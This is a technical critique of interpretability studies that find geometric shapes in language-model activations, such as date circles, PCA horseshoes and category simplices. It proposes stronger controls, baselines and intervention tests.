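Keeping only the prompts that a model answered correctly can also affect the result. Each question has three possible answers, so some correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the three names at random. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 81 percent of the date prompts correctly, so it would have known about 88 percent of the answers that the analysis kept. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered 36 percent correctly, so it would have known only about 11 percent of its kept answers and guessed the rest.

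Filtering for correct answers can also favor prompts where a shortcut works. If a model tends to name the first person in the prompt, that person will be the answer in most of the prompts it gets right. The relevant date then usually appears in the same position, which removes some of the variation between activations and may make the shape look cleaner than it is across all prompts.

A simple check is to score the wrong answers too, once labeled with the correct person's date and once with the date of the person the model named. If the model uses the circle to choose its answer, the activation for a wrong answer should be near the named person's date. If the activation is still near the correct person's date, the model has the information but doesn't use it to answer.

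### Horseshoes and phantom waves

Some shapes appear in almost any data that change gradually. In *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) studied the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 669 roll calls in 2005. They measured the distance d between two members as roughly the share of votes on which the two disagreed. They considered d most meaningful for members who vote alike, so they replaced it with 1 − e⁻ᵈ, which compresses long distances. Multidimensional scaling then produced two horseshoes, one for each party, and PCA on the votes gave a similar picture.

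The model used to explain the horseshoe places members at equal intervals on a straight line from left to right, so the curve is not built in. For three members at 0, 0.5 and 1, the compression puts the middle member 0.39 from each end and the ends 0.63 apart. On a straight line the ends would have to be 0.79 apart, so the middle member has to move off the line. With hundreds of members, the result is a smooth arch.

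The same arch follows from the eigenvectors. For a member at position x, the first coordinate is roughly cos πx, which falls steadily from one end to the other. The second is roughly cos 2πx, which falls and then rises again. Because cos 2πx = 2 cos² πx − 1, plotting the second coordinate against the first gives a parabola.

Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss M. Shinn's result that PCA can also produce waves from smooth signals and signals shifted in time. For example, if each of a hundred recordings contains a single bump at a different moment, the principal components oscillate even though no recording does, and plotting one component against another can give an attractive curve. Dyer and Kording also point out that very different datasets can have the same principal components. In one of their examples, a single line tracing the outline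 of a dinosaur has the same components as a plain cloud of points.

Researchers have used PCA to show that the years of the twentieth century lie on a U-shaped curve in language models. If activations for nearby years are similar, and activations for distant years are all about equally different, PCA will produce a U. The curve is then an accurate picture of the distances, but it shows only that similarity fades as years get further apart. We would expect that of almost any ordered quantity, so the curve is weak evidence that the model treats years as positions on an arc.

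Held-out data can't expose this kind of artifact because, unlike overfitting, it comes from a general property of the activations, so the same curve will appear for the test prompts.

Smooth activations also affect SMDS, even though it doesn't look for the directions with the most variance. If each date has its own direction and partly shares those of neighbouring dates, a linear map can recover almost any smooth function of the date, including the coordinates of a circle, a semicircle or a line. A useful control would be to run SMDS on simulated activations that become less similar the further apart two dates are within the year, with no link between December and January. The circle should score clearly higher on the real activations than on the simulated ones.

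### Polytopes from random categories

Clusters have a similar problem in spaces with thousands of dimensions. Park and colleagues proposed that categories form polytopes, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated their analysis with made-up categories, each with about a hundred unrelated objects. These also formed a simplex, as did animal categories when random vectors replaced the model's trained word vectors.

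This is partly because random directions in many dimensions are nearly at right angles. In the 2,048 dimensions of the Gemma model that Park and colleagues used, the cosine of the angle between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.022. A random vector is also extremely unlikely to fall inside the polytope formed by a few others. According to the critique, this becomes likely only with more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ categories. A handful of categories will therefore form the corners of a polytope whether or not they mean anything.

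The analysis also rescales the word vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. If a model had no more words than dimensions, whitening could make all of its word vectors exactly perpendicular. The critique gives an example with six tokens, the letters a to f. It groups the first three as "bleggs" and the others as "rubes", and shows that these invented categories satisfy the relationships in the original theorem.

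In a reply to an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an author of the original paper agreed that the first experiments lacked sufficient baselines. The team had since added a control that shuffled the word vectors. A category and its subcategory were still at right angles in the sense the theorem predicts, because they shared words. For example, the shuffled version of one category might contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent category would contain those words and three more.

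When the team then estimated the vectors for the two levels from separate parts of the data, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. This is good evidence that the hierarchy is real and that its levels are at right angles, but it doesn't support the claim that the members of a category form a simplex.

The size of the simplex may be more informative than its existence. One commenter on the earlier post drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and found that they also formed simplices, but with corners closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. The check was informal, but comparing sizes could give a result that differs from chance, whereas a test for whether a simplex exists almost always finds one.

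### Does the model use the shape?

A shape can be present in the activations without affecting the model's answers. To test whether a shape affects the answers, Tiblias and colleagues damaged the part of the activation that SMDS had identified and measured how often the model still answered correctly.

They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the three tasks where accuracy had been highest: dates, seasons and phases of the day. For each task they fitted a projection to m dimensions on half of the data. They then drew m random numbers from a bell curve, mapped them back into activation space, and added the result to the first-layer activation at the last token of the date or time. The model processed the rest of the prompt as usual.

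Accuracy fell steadily as the noise grew, even with m as low as 2. Noise spread over the whole activation did more damage, but noise in a randomly chosen subspace of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The noise also disturbed the shapes at later tokens, although later layers still formed a vaguely organised version of them.

This shows that the model needs something in those few dimensions, but not that it needs a circle. In the first layer, the activation at "January" probably encodes mainly which month it is. Enough noise there could make January look like another month, and the model would then give wrong answers whether it stored the months in a ring or as twelve unrelated points.

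The random subspaces are also a weak baseline. Two random dimensions out of 3,072 contain on average less than 0.1 percent of the variance in the activations, so noise in them is unlikely to damage anything important. Noise in any subspace that carried information about the month would probably have lowered accuracy more. A better test would compare the circle's subspace with subspaces fitted to a line, to clusters, or to a scrambled calendar, using noise of the same size in activation space. If noise in each of them lowered accuracy equally, the effect would come from the information about the date and not from its circular arrangement.

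A small effect from noise can also be misleading. Noise had the least effect for times of day, even when it covered the whole activation. Tiblias and colleagues explain that the token they disturbed in "19:37" contained only the minutes, and the hour is usually enough to answer the question. Noise also had a weaker effect in later layers, perhaps because the model had already copied the information to other tokens.

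A stronger test is to move an activation to a chosen place and check whether the answer changes as the shape predicts. Engels and colleagues did this for calendar arithmetic by moving activations around the circle. For the bus prompts, one could move the activation for Anna's date from January to July in small steps, once along the circle and once straight through the middle. If the model uses the circle, the steps along it should have the same effect as changing the date to February, March and so on, and the model should stop naming Anna as the first person once her date passes the next earliest one. The steps through the middle should give less predictable answers. Adding noise can't distinguish these two paths because it only destroys information.

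Tiblias and colleagues also found that tasks with better SMDS scores tended to have higher accuracy in the three Llama models that performed above chance (rank correlation 0.513, p = 0.017; ordinary correlation 0.560). In the three models of their main analysis, which come from different families, the rank correlation was −0.034. They attribute this to most models organising the information well but some struggling to use it when they produce an answer.

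The p-values match a sample of 21 points, which would be seven tasks in each of three models. These points aren't independent, and much of the correlation could come from differences between tasks. Questions about seasons have four possible labels, and clusters can score very high on them. Questions about historical events require the model to recall dates, and their scores are much lower. If the season questions are also easier to answer, score and accuracy will rise together even if the model doesn't use the shape to answer.

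Comparing models on the same task avoids this problem, and the published results for dates don't show a clear relation. The circle's bootstrap score is 2.27 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 2.21 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but their accuracies are 81 and 39 percent. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct has the highest circle score of the seven bootstrapped models, at 2.86, but answers at about chance level, so a clear circle is not enough for good answers. It would be easier to judge whether a clear circle helps by checking, prompt by prompt, whether a model makes more mistakes when the activation is far from its proper place on the circle.

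### Other prompts and other models

Random held-out prompts come from the same template as the training prompts, so they share its regularities. The season prompts name the season that serves as the label, so W could learn to detect the word "fall" in the question. It would then succeed on every held-out prompt that names the season the same way, but it might fail on a prompt that gave only the date.

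The same problem affects probes intended for monitoring models, such as probes for whether a statement is true. Suppose most false statements in the training data combine words that rarely occur together. A probe could learn to detect unusual combinations and still do well on held-out statements from the same list. It would then classify a true statement as false if its words were an unusual combination. Grouped splits, which keep whole templates or topics out of training, can reveal such shortcuts, but only if the held-out groups differ from the training groups in the feature the probe relies on.

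Stress can also stay low when a new wording shifts all the dates read from W. Suppose W puts dates on a perfect circle for the original prompts, and a new wording rotates the whole circle by three months. The stress among the new prompts is still zero, but every date read using W would be wrong by three months. If half of the test prompts had the old wording and half the new one, the distances between the two groups would no longer match the target distances, and stress would rise to about 0.20. Tests on new wordings should therefore mix old and new prompts.

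Tiblias and colleagues also wrote all their prompts in English, used the Gregorian calendar and assumed that December is cold. They left out vague expressions such as "in the morning" and "next week", which are common in ordinary text but have no exact place on a shape.

The results are also limited to models from 2024, of which only the instruction-tuned Llama models answered better than chance overall. A newer model that could answer nearly all of the prompts would make the filter for correct answers almost irrelevant and allow a fairer test of whether better shapes go with better answers. Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer. In such a model, the answer may no longer be computed at the last token of the prompt, so a low score there wouldn't show that the circle had disappeared. Researchers would have to look for it in the tokens the model writes.
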